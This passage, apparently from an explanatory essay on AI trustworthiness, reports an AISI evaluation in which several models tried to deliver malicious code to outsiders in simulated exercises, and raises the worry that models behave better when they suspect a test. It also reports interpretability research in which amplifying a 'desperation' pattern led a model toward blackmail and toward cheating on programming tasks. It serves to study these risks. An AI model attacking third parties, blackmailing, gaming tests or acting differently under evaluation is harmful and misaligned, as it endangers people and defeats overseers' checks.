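AISI also built 100 simulated exercises to test whether the July behaviour was an anomaly. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

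| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
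| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

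The three Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 almost never attacked, and they usually gave the right reason. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI is less sure, because the newer models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. The same difficulty arises when a prisoner behaves well in a treatment programme. Researchers could compare runs in which a newer model suspected a test with runs in which it did not, but there are few cases to compare if the model almost never attacks. Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs, which is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, even if every run is independent.

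### Are language models "affectless"?

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, found that several families of models process emotion in identifiable places. They could also change which emotion a model inferred by altering its internal representation of the circumstances, such as who was responsible for an event. Research of this kind has made it harder to assume that language models have nothing like emotion, as people who compare them to psychopaths usually do.

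That could be only cognitive empathy, since the models were working out what someone else felt. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) also looked for effects on conduct. The researchers found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to emotions such as fear, calm and desperation. Amplifying the desperation pattern made the model more likely to use blackmail in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks it could not solve honestly, while amplifying the calm pattern made both less likely.

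The researchers call these patterns "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything. "Affectless" may be accurate if it means that the model has no experience, but it is misleading if it means that nothing inside the model influences its behaviour as emotions influence people's. For trust, the effect on conduct matters more, and that effect can be harmful. Guilt restrains people, but desperation drives some of them to fraud, and a model that has learned from human writing may have learned both tendencies.

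Asking a model whether it feels anything is unlikely to settle the question. Berg and Lulla describe a 2025 experiment in which features linked to deception and role-play controlled whether models claimed to have experiences. If researchers can switch such a claim on or off, neither the claim nor its absence is good evidence about whether the model feels anything.

### How people respond to sympathy from a machine

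Psychopathic managers seemed to gain trust by displaying emotions they did not feel, but their followers presumably believed the emotions were real. People who use a chatbot usually know they are talking to a machine. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants, that tested how much this knowledge matters. Participants described an emotional situation and received a sympathetic reply. An AI system wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs.

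Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. This belief mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling or care, and less for those that showed understanding. People therefore seem to value both the words and the feeling they believe is behind them. This gives companies a reason to be vague about whether a person or an AI is answering their customers.

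A good reply can outweigh people's preference for human sympathy. In *Third-Party Evaluators Perceive AI as More Compassionate Than Expert Humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked people to judge responses written for somebody else. The judges rated the AI system's responses as more compassionate than those of human responders, including trained crisis workers, even when they knew which was which. Knowing that a response came from an AI may have lowered its rating less here because the judges did not need the sympathy themselves.

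Both sets of experiments measured how people perceived a message. A person can find a chatbot's replies kind but refuse to let it manage their savings, or find them cold but trust it with their savings because it has never made a mistake. Researchers could test whether expressed sympathy affects trust by having people receive sympathetic or neutral messages from an AI system and then decide how much of their own money to let it manage.
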